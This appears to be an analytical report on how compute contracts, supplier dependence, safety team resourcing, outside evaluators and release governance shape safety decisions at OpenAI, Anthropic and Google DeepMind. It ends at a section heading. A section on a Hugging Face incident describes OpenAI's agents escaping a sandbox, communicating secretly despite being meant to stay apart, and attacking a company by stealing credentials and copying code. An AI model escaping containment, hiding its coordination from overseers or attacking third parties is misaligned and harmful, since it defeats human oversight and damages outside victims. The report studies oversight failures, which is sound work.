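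The delay costs the developer $8.4 billion. That figure excludes the $21 billion for computing, which the developer owes either way, although an executive arguing for an early launch might well mention it. Because the developer's bills are fixed, the smaller profit becomes a shortage of cash. If the developer could cancel $1 billion a month of computing on 90 days' notice, it would save $3 billion and end the six months with $600 million more than it started with, but it might then struggle to get the capacity back.

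The loss also depends heavily on how many customers leave for competitors. If none left, the delay would cost $4.2 billion and the developer would still gain $1.8 billion in cash. A delay is therefore much easier to afford when rivals are waiting too.

If Anthropic paused training, it would probably find a use for the freed chips, since it says customers want more computing than it has. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66 per cent of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use, and at most 27 per cent on serving paying customers. A pause could free some chips to serve customers, though chips set up for training may be less suitable for this.

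Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that it had delayed the initial training of a new frontier model by more than a month to protect it better against theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It also warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. The delay is good evidence that large computing commitments like Anthropic's don't rule out a short pause, but it doesn't show whether they would allow one of six months.

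Financing from a supplier can make slow sales more expensive. Anthropic may pay some of its Broadcom lease bills by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that the notes carry 9 per cent interest, but that if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 per cent and Broadcom could convert the notes into shares at 85 per cent of the market price. On the full $42 billion, the extra interest would be about $1.7 billion a year, and the notes would convert into shares worth about $49 billion. If a safety delay caused Anthropic to miss the conditions, these terms would apply even if nobody at Broadcom objected to the delay.

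### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27 per cent of the company and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing contracts but kept the right to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032.

Microsoft and OpenAI loosened these terms in April 2026. Microsoft's licence still lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap. OpenAI had already found other suppliers, including Oracle and Amazon. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years. OpenAI now depends less on Microsoft, while Amazon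 has large stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

A licence can let a supplier make its own safety decisions. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022, before the two companies' joint safety board had approved it. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it. OpenAI could not have prevented that test by being careful with its own products. Anthropic seems to keep more control in its arrangement with the cloud companies, because it sets Claude's prices and delivers the service itself even when a customer buys through Amazon or Google.

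### When the supplier is also the owner

Google DeepMind can't bargain with competing suppliers of computing power as an independent company could. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014, and supplies its chips, pays its staff and decides who runs it. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had proposed a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought a single company shouldn't control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring without agreeing.

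DeepMind had little to bargain with. Its 2019 accounts show that it lost about £477 million and that its parent waived £1.1 billion of its debt. The founders could have resigned, but Google would have kept the technology, the computers and probably many of the researchers. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, which made separation even harder.

DeepMind's founders obtained a promise in 2014 that Google would not use their technology for weapons or surveillance. In February 2025, Google dropped its public pledge against both uses. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, co-wrote the announcement, so this isn't a clear case of Google overruling him. Still, it shows that an owner's promise offers little protection if nobody outside the company can enforce it.

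Google's ownership also has an advantage for safety. DeepMind doesn't have to raise money every year, and its parent earns large profits from advertising. Google could afford to hold back a model for six months far more easily than a company that depends on selling AI. DeepMind's caution therefore depends heavily on what Google wants.

### What competition authorities found

Competition authorities have examined these partnerships more closely than anyone else outside the companies. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) closed its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2025. It found that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 and that this had not since become control, so there was no new merger to investigate. It stressed that it had not cleared the partnership of competition concerns. In November 2024, the CMA found that Google had not gained material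 influence over Anthropic. It had dropped its inquiry into Amazon and Anthropic in September 2024 because Anthropic's British business was too small for the merger rules to apply, so it did not decide whether Amazon had material influence.

The US Federal Trade Commission studied all three partnerships. Its staff reported in January 2025 that the cloud companies had gained various rights to consultation, exclusivity and some control, and that the developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that the deals could make switching more expensive and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers, but did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

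In its case over Google's dominance of internet search, the US Department of Justice proposed in November 2024 that Google sell its AI investments. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would harm it, and the department dropped the proposal in March 2025. Anthropic evidently considered losing Google's money more dangerous than keeping Google as an investor.

These inquiries are imperfect evidence about safety because the authorities asked whether the deals reduced competition or changed who controlled a company, not whether a supplier had influenced the testing or release of a model. The British decisions on Anthropic are also out of date. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $265.6 billion by mid-2026, excluding its leases from Broadcom. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic thinks its ties to the cloud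 companies may bring more scrutiny.

### Whether dependence gives suppliers control

A supplier has less power over a customer that has alternatives. A developer's only supplier of computing power can shut it down by leaving, but a developer with four equal suppliers can lose one, postpone some research and continue serving its customers. Partly for this reason, Anthropic has written software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes says this variety gives Anthropic more room for error than a smaller laboratory. He adds that capacity under contract does not necessarily have power and permits. In a general shortage, the remaining suppliers may also have nothing to spare.

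Anthropic is also leasing chips directly and paying other companies for buildings and power, under a plan called Anthropic Direct. This reduces its dependence on cloud companies that sell competing models, but increases its dependence on Broadcom and lenders.

Those companies depend on Anthropic in turn. In October 2026 Blackstone and three banks arranged $63 billion to buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must cover any shortfall between the equipment's sale price and 72.5 per cent of the outstanding amount. If $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would owe $14 billion. UA.News puts Broadcom's maximum liability at about $43 billion. Broadcom therefore has a strong reason not to make a threat that could bankrupt Anthropic.

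Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, which gives them a reason not to interrupt its computing. If either did and Anthropic's value fell by a tenth, that supplier would lose over $10 billion on its shares alone. Smaller threats are more credible because they would do little damage to the supplier's investment. For example, a cloud company could meet its own computing needs before filling Anthropic's next order, or offer a worse price when a contract ends.

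It is also hard to predict which safety decisions a supplier would want. Amazon and Google collect their minimum payments whether Claude is on sale or not. As shareholders and resellers, they gain from an early release, but as competitors they might welcome a delay. A cloud company could also press for more testing if it worried about hosting a model that broke into other people's computers.

The contract terms Anthropic has disclosed and the competition authorities' published findings show no case of a supplier ordering a developer to release a model, shorten its tests or abandon a pause. Microsoft came closest in November 2023, when its job offers helped OpenAI's staff force Altman's return, but that dispute was over who should run the company. In India, Microsoft bypassed a safety review but did not tell OpenAI what to release. The lack of a documented order is only weak evidence that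 suppliers never apply this kind of pressure, because a private call about delivery dates would leave little trace. The pressure to earn enough to pay for the computing power is much better documented, and Anthropic accepted that pressure when it signed the contracts.

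## What safety teams receive in money, computing power and staff

A developer that struggles to get enough chips has to ration them among its teams. At OpenAI, researchers must apply to top executives for computing credits before they can start a project, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Executives can therefore limit a safety team's work without giving it orders. The team needs chips to run its tests, staff to study the results and time to do both before launch. People outside the team usually decide how much of each it gets.

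Suppose testing a new model takes 60,000 chip-hours and the launch is two weeks away. A team with 250 chips can finish in ten days. A team with 50 chips would need 50 days, so it would complete only 28 per cent of the testing by launch. Whoever approves hiring can cause a similar shortfall. If the tests flag 4,000 worrying conversations and each tester can check 40 a day, five testers need 20 days to read them, and extra chips won't speed them up.

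If the launch were a week earlier, even the team with 250 chips would have finished only 70 per cent of its work. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that a company gains a clear economic advantage from having the best model on the market for longer, but its researchers become more confident that a model is safe the longer they test it. He called the two "at least theoretically in tension".

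A safety team that reports to a product head depends on someone who may have promised customers a launch date. The product head can move the team's staff onto customer complaints and may decide which of the team's findings reach the chief executive. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board then has less chance of learning the facts for itself, so the product head's proposal is more likely to go ahead.

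Executives who care about safety may still refuse a safety team's request for chips. People close to OpenAI told The Irish Times that researchers outside language models often got no computing credits, or too few to test their ideas, and that the teams working on images and video felt neglected. OpenAI was concentrating on ChatGPT because it faced strong competitors and had to justify a $500 billion valuation to investors. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, rejected this account and said that long-term research still took most of OpenAI's compute. Both accounts could be accurate, since the long-term research Chen described would include work on language models.

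### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led it. They planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one and then scale up its work, which would require vast amounts of compute.

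In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". The summary at the top of the announcement left out the four-year period. Leike commented that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He left out "secured to date", which tied the promise to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, however much it bought later.

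If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and its total tripled every year, 20 units would be 20 per cent of the first year's compute, 6.7 per cent of the second's and 2.2 per cent of the third's. The timing was also unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said OpenAI never explained whether the team would get 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent every year, or very little until the fourth year. The table shows the share of OpenAI's growing compute that the team would get under each schedule.

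| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent of each year's total | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 units | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

Under the reading in the top row, the safety team would get 40 times as much compute as under either of the bottom two. That reading fits the words "secured to date" badly, but people who remembered only "20% of compute" could easily have expected that much.

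"Secured" is also vague, since it could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received. OpenAI dedicated the compute to the problem of controlling superintelligence, rather than to the Superalignment team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted the compute they used towards the 20 per cent.

Six people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that it never received close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reassessed compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute in between. The sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those who made the decisions. The team still published some work, including a December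 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

Kahn doesn't say what percentage the team did receive, and less than a year of the four-year pledge had passed. If OpenAI meant to provide the 20 per cent in equal yearly parts, a team with 5 per cent of the compute would have been on schedule. The refusals are stronger evidence against OpenAI, because a company that meant to keep the pledge had good reason to grant extra requests from a team so far below the promised total. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike publicly supported their account after resigning in May 2024, writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute".

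Five of the sources said the safety team had more trouble getting computing power after November 2023, when Sutskever lost his influence at OpenAI after voting to dismiss Altman in the board's failed attempt to remove him. They thought Sutskever had been the only team member with enough standing to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research, according to Goldman (2024).

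OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman replied publicly to Leike that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work". They emphasized testing models in development more than theories about future ones. According to Kahn, they didn't say how much compute the team had received.

In August 2024, Altman reaffirmed that OpenAI would give at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety measures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. This version could commit more computing power than the original pledge, because it doesn't limit the base to the compute of July 2023. But "safety measures" could include filters on ChatGPT, whereas OpenAI had described the 2023 effort as additional to its work on current products. OpenAI could therefore meet the later version without providing any more chips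 for research on superintelligence.

### Closing a team or moving its staff

The members of Superalignment kept their jobs when OpenAI disbanded the team, but whether they could continue their research depended on their new managers. If 25 researchers each spent three-fifths of their time on their earlier research, for example, OpenAI would employ as many safety researchers as before but get only as much of that work as 15 would do full time. The researchers would also have lost their shared budget and a leader who could argue for it.

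Moving safety researchers onto the teams that train models can help, because they may notice a problem while it's still easy to fix, whereas a separate team might not find it until just before launch. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes defended OpenAI's 2024 reorganization but conceded that critics had good reason to doubt whether it would give safety enough priority.

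In late 2024, OpenAI closed another team, AGI Readiness, which had studied the risks of AGI, including the danger that a few companies would control too much of the technology. Rosie Campbell, a former member, testified in Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI gave the staff a chance to find other jobs in the company, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She left because she saw no opening that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do. An offer of reassignment therefore does not guarantee that staff can continue their work.

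Campbell also testified that developing commercial AI products required a lot of compute, but that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The Superalignment team's leaders would probably have disagreed, since their plan required a lot of compute. Campbell's team studied questions that need researchers more than chips, so its share of OpenAI's compute would have been a poor measure of how well the company supported it.

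There is also a dispute over whether OpenAI closed its Preparedness team or moved its staff. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded Preparedness at the end of that month. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

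OpenAI assigned responsibility for biological and cyber risks to different senior staff in existing teams, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness, stayed at OpenAI to work on AI that can improve itself, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

The disagreement is over whether these people still form a team. This matters because risks can combine. One group might find that a model is good at breaking into computers, and another that it can hide its actions from monitoring, without either realising how dangerous the two skills would be together. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now had an overview of all the risks. OpenAI said the leaders responsible for each risk all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety, who could bring their findings together if she had the time and staff.

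*OpenAI Report Card*, a report by campaigners, counts Preparedness as the fourth safety team that OpenAI has dissolved in about two years, after Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. It places the closure just before the attack on Hugging Face, although the Financial Times dated it to the weeks afterwards. OpenAI denies dissolving Preparedness, so it is more accurate to count three closures and one disputed reorganisation.

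A company can also weaken a safety team without closing or reorganising it, by not replacing people who leave. Nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). Departures on that scale can harm a team's work as much as a formal closure, and the company doesn't have to announce them.

### What counts as safety work

Companies have increased their safety resources too. Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to safety work in August 2026, six times as many people as remained on Superalignment when that team closed. In the same month, OpenAI described a new monitoring system that adds about 20 per cent to the compute cost of the work it covers. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). OpenAI had also paused some training of its newest models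 for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems.

The monitoring adds 20 per cent to the compute used by the work it monitors, not to OpenAI's total. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on compute, of which $500 million goes to monitored work. Monitoring would add $100 million, or 1 per cent of the company's original bill. The 2023 pledge also used the figure of 20 per cent, but for research on future systems. OpenAI could probably count the monitoring towards Altman's later promise about "safety measures".

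Staff numbers are just as hard to compare, because companies can describe the same job in different ways. Suppose a developer employs 2,000 people, including these 400:

| Work | Staff | What else the company might call it |
|---|---|---|
| Research on controlling future AI | 30 | Basic research |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 50 | Product testing |
| Monitoring AI agents | 60 | Reliability |
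| Protecting models from theft | 100 | Information security |
| Preventing harmful or false answers | 160 | Product quality |

The developer could truthfully say that 1.5 per cent of its staff work on safety if it counted only the 30 researchers, or 20 per cent if it counted everyone in the table. A rival that reported 5 per cent might be doing more on safety than this developer, or less, depending on whom it counted.

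The length of a transfer matters as well as its size. If 150 engineers returned to product work after three months, they would have done roughly as much safety work as 38 new hires do in a year. A short transfer might fix a security weakness, but it wouldn't support a research programme that needs several years.

Computing power is even harder to divide by purpose. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can also make it a more dependable product, so a company could call the same chip-hours safety or product development. Tom's Hardware's breakdown of Anthropic's computing bill, for example, doesn't separate safety research from work to make Claude more capable. Chen's statement about long-term research at OpenAI doesn't separate them either, because he included work towards an automated researcher, which could serve both purposes.

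A record of refused requests would be more useful than any of these totals. A team that uses 1 per cent of a company's compute and never waits for chips may be better supplied than one that uses 5 per cent and has half its requests refused. The people who oversee safety work also need their own staff. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, found no public evidence that the Safety and Security Committee had dedicated staff, although OpenAI must provide the Foundation with the personnel it reasonably needs.

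### Who pays outside evaluators and lets them in

Outside evaluators don't report to a company's executives, but they may still depend on the company for money. An evaluator that earns $4 million of its $10 million income from one developer could risk losing 40 per cent of its income by publishing a harsh report. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has sought to avoid this by refusing payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free computing credits and access to models.

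Investors in an evaluator can create a different conflict of interest. Goodfire, a commercial company that makes tools for examining the inner workings of AI models, now assesses OpenAI's systems. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, took a small stake in Goodfire in 2025. The stake doesn't show that Goodfire is biased, but readers of its reports should know about it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods.

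An evaluator that takes no fee still depends on the developer for access. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received the full 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could also redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redacted material.

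Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers, two of them from METR, investigated the Hugging Face attack during six days on site. That is at most 18 person-days of work. Not For Private Gain reports that the roughly 1,200 agents involved had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. With more time or more people, they could have checked more of the material themselves.

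In September 2026, after Anthropic made a similar pledge, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

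The table combines details from ITPro, Mother Jones and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to |
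| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Access only to models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access"; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, but Goodfire will also publish findings |

Apollo's six people will have roughly 500 working days between them, compared with the 18 available for the Hugging Face investigation. Apollo will depend on OpenAI for the computing power to run its tests, as OpenAI's own safety researchers do.

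The main objection to the agreements is that employees can see much more than the assessors can. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such assessments, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

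thezvi welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to work with such credible assessors, but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, is more hostile and says the assessments are not truly independent. The reported restrictions support the criticism that both make, since an ordinary employee doesn't need approval for each colleague she talks to. But OpenAI has legitimate reasons to restrict some access, because an assessor could leak trade secrets or information that would help someone steal a model.

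Apollo has better publication terms than METR and Redwood had in the summer. It will publish two reports. OpenAI can request redactions to protect confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

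That last restriction would make it harder to expose shortages like the one Superalignment's staff described. Suppose an employee told Apollo that executives had refused her team the chips to finish a test. If the refusal appeared only in a Slack message, Apollo could not read the message, and if OpenAI declined to confirm her account, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined.

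## Who decides on a release, and what they stand to gain

Outside assessors such as Apollo can criticise OpenAI's models, but they can't stop the company from releasing them. Inside OpenAI, staff test a model, a committee advises on the results and executives decide whether to release it. Directors can overrule the executives if the board learns of a problem in time.

### From test results to a launch

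OpenAI divides a model's development into three stages. Researchers train and test the model in sealed computing environments, then employees use it for practical work, and then customers get access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model has to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the main thresholds for when its models need safeguards. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks how well a model can help create biological and chemical threats, attack computer networks and improve AI itself. A model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm reaches the High level, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model that could open up new routes to severe harm reaches the Critical level, which requires safeguards during development as well.

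OpenAI staff write one report on what the model can do and another on the planned safeguards. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. The leaders decide, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that they can decide without the group's participation. The Safety and Security Committee can then review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

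Anthropic's staff write similar reports but send them directly to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the company's safety framework. These two decide whether to release the model, and before it goes on sale they send their decision and the evidence for it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Stelling and colleagues based this account on a version of the framework that Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The new version dropped Anthropic's promise to pause even if its competitors didn't.

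Google DeepMind has published much less. Its framework leaves decisions to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". The February 2025 version gave three councils at DeepMind and Google as examples but did not explain how they decide or what happens if they disagree.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who write the reports; no standing committee | Not stated |
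| Who decides | Company leaders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Unspecified governance bodies |
| Who can overrule them | Safety and Security Committee; board | Board | Google's management, as owner |
| Who else sees the decision | No one specified | Long-Term Benefit Trust | No one specified |
| Who votes | Directors, if the decision reaches them | Directors, if the decision reaches them | Not stated |

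### Votes, advice and petitions

None of the three companies has published a rule that requires a vote on every release. The directors of OpenAI and Anthropic can hold a binding vote, but they may never vote if nobody brings them a dispute. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only gives advice, so if it recommended a delay and the company's leaders disagreed, the launch would go ahead unless directors intervened.

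Anthropic's trustees see release decisions in advance, and Anthropic consults them when it changes its safety framework. Since they can act only through the directors, they might not have time to act on an objection before the launch.

Employees don't vote on releases. They can petition executives, who are free to ignore them. TIME reported in August 2024 that nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind had signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, and that employees had received no meaningful response. OpenAI's staff succeeded in getting Sam Altman reinstated in November 2023 because they could credibly threaten to leave together, but few safety disputes would unite almost an entire company.

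Stelling and colleagues scored the written safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The table gives some of their scores for how much oversight the companies promise.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance overall | 35% | 49% | 12% |
| Board committee that oversees risk | 90% | 25% | 10% or less |
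| Oversight body outside the board | 0% | 75% | 10% |
| Executive in charge of risk | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Internal audit | 0% | 25% | 10% |
| External audit | 50% | 75% | 10% |

The median governance score across the 12 companies was 20 per cent. A company that copied the best practice from each of its rivals would have scored 75 per cent, so most could promise far more without inventing new practices. All 12 scored zero on a commitment to let outside evaluators write their findings without interference.

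These scores rate documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. OpenAI, for example, scored zero for an oversight body outside the board, although the OpenAI Foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's trust. OpenAI last updated its framework in April 2025, before the restructuring that set out the Foundation's current role.

### What the Safety and Security Committee can do

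The committee belongs to the Foundation, so the company's executives can't abolish it. Under OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General, it oversees safety and security in developing and deploying models. A contract between the Foundation and the company must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in these areas. The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release. The Foundation must notify the Attorney General before making any material change to these powers.

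The mission-only rule binds both the committee's members and the company's directors. It bars them from considering shareholders' financial interests or "any other interest", so a director couldn't justify a risky launch by arguing that employees deserved a higher share price or that a large customer was waiting. She could still argue for the same launch date on the grounds that falling behind a less careful competitor would harm the mission.

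OpenAI hasn't published the contract or explained how it defines a safety and security issue, according to Not For Private Gain. Outsiders therefore can't tell which actions need the committee's approval.

The best public evidence of how the committee works is the testimony its chair, Zico Kolter, gave in Musk's lawsuit on 12 May 2026. He said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions the committee's requests for more information had delayed a model. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

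His testimony is good evidence that the committee does more than approve what executives send it. In his published remarks, Kolter doesn't identify the models or say how long the delays lasted, so it is harder to tell how much they cost OpenAI. Executives might readily accept a three-day delay but fight a three-month one. Their lack of resistance could mean that they respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything very expensive.

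### The Hugging Face incident

On the day Kolter testified, OpenAI's AI agents were starting to communicate through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. OpenAI was training and testing them on hacking tasks, without the safeguards it puts on its commercial products, in a sandbox that was supposed to block internet access.

Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents had reached the internet by 26 May and that an internal team noticed. The staff who saw the early activity didn't grasp its significance, and testing continued. According to Not For Private Gain, employees responding to suspicious activity on 27 June traced it to the hacking evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required".

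The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and resumed the hacking evaluations on 7 July. The agents soon found another way to communicate. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face over a weekend, taking more than 17,000 actions. They stole credentials and copied private code. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

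OpenAI had tools that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but admitted they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". In August it also conceded that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. More than six weeks passed between the agents reaching the internet and the attack, so directors who heard about the escape in May would have had time to order a halt.

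Nobody outside OpenAI appears to know whether the committee heard about it before the attack. In late July, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). This establishes that the committee had a role after the attack, but its role in the decisions to continue and then resume testing is still unknown.

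The incident exposed a weakness in any oversight system that focuses on releases. The model that did most of the hacking was unreleased and OpenAI wasn't about to sell it, so the committee had no launch to delay. The committee's authority also covers development, but the important decisions were whether to keep an evaluation running and when to restart it, and staff made them within days. If staff regarded the activity as a technical fault, they had little reason to tell directors.

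California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes his claim that the company's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. The Foundation is also a defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

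The known facts fit Bonta's explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, in which engineers misunderstood what they were seeing. The employees who advised against stopping the evaluation may not have been thinking about a launch date or share sale. David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, argued after leaving that the company fixes problems only when they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. His criticism doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and it fits the decision to repair the server and restart the tests three days later.

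OpenAI has since tightened its rules. It stopped some work until it met new security requirements, and Amelia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed for "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. OpenAI also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

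These changes move some checks earlier, when they might have caught the Hugging Face problem. Directors are still not guaranteed a role in those checks. OpenAI says only that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee.

### Whether part-time directors can keep up

The committee's members are part-time directors. If five of them each spent one day a week on committee work, their combined time would equal that of one full-time employee. OpenAI runs tests involving more than a thousand agents at once, so the directors need staff to follow incidents daily and decide which ones to show them.

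The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and Not For Private Gain found that the announced hires worked on grants and general operations. As of September, the Foundation still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both the Foundation and the company, testified in May that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". His description omits the Foundation's duty to oversee the company's safety decisions.

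The company must provide the Foundation with staff and resources free of charge, and if the two disagree about what it must provide, the memorandum gives the Foundation's board the final say. The board could therefore demand more safety analysts, so the Foundation can't easily blame the company for a shortage of staff. But most of the board's members also sit on the company's board, so the demand would go largely to the same people who made it.

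The committee gained an expert in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined it and the Foundation's board. He did not join the company's board, so he became the second independent director that the memorandum required the Foundation to have. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI at about 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He is therefore unlikely to treat a warning as routine, provided that he is told about it.

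### Shares and the timing of a sale

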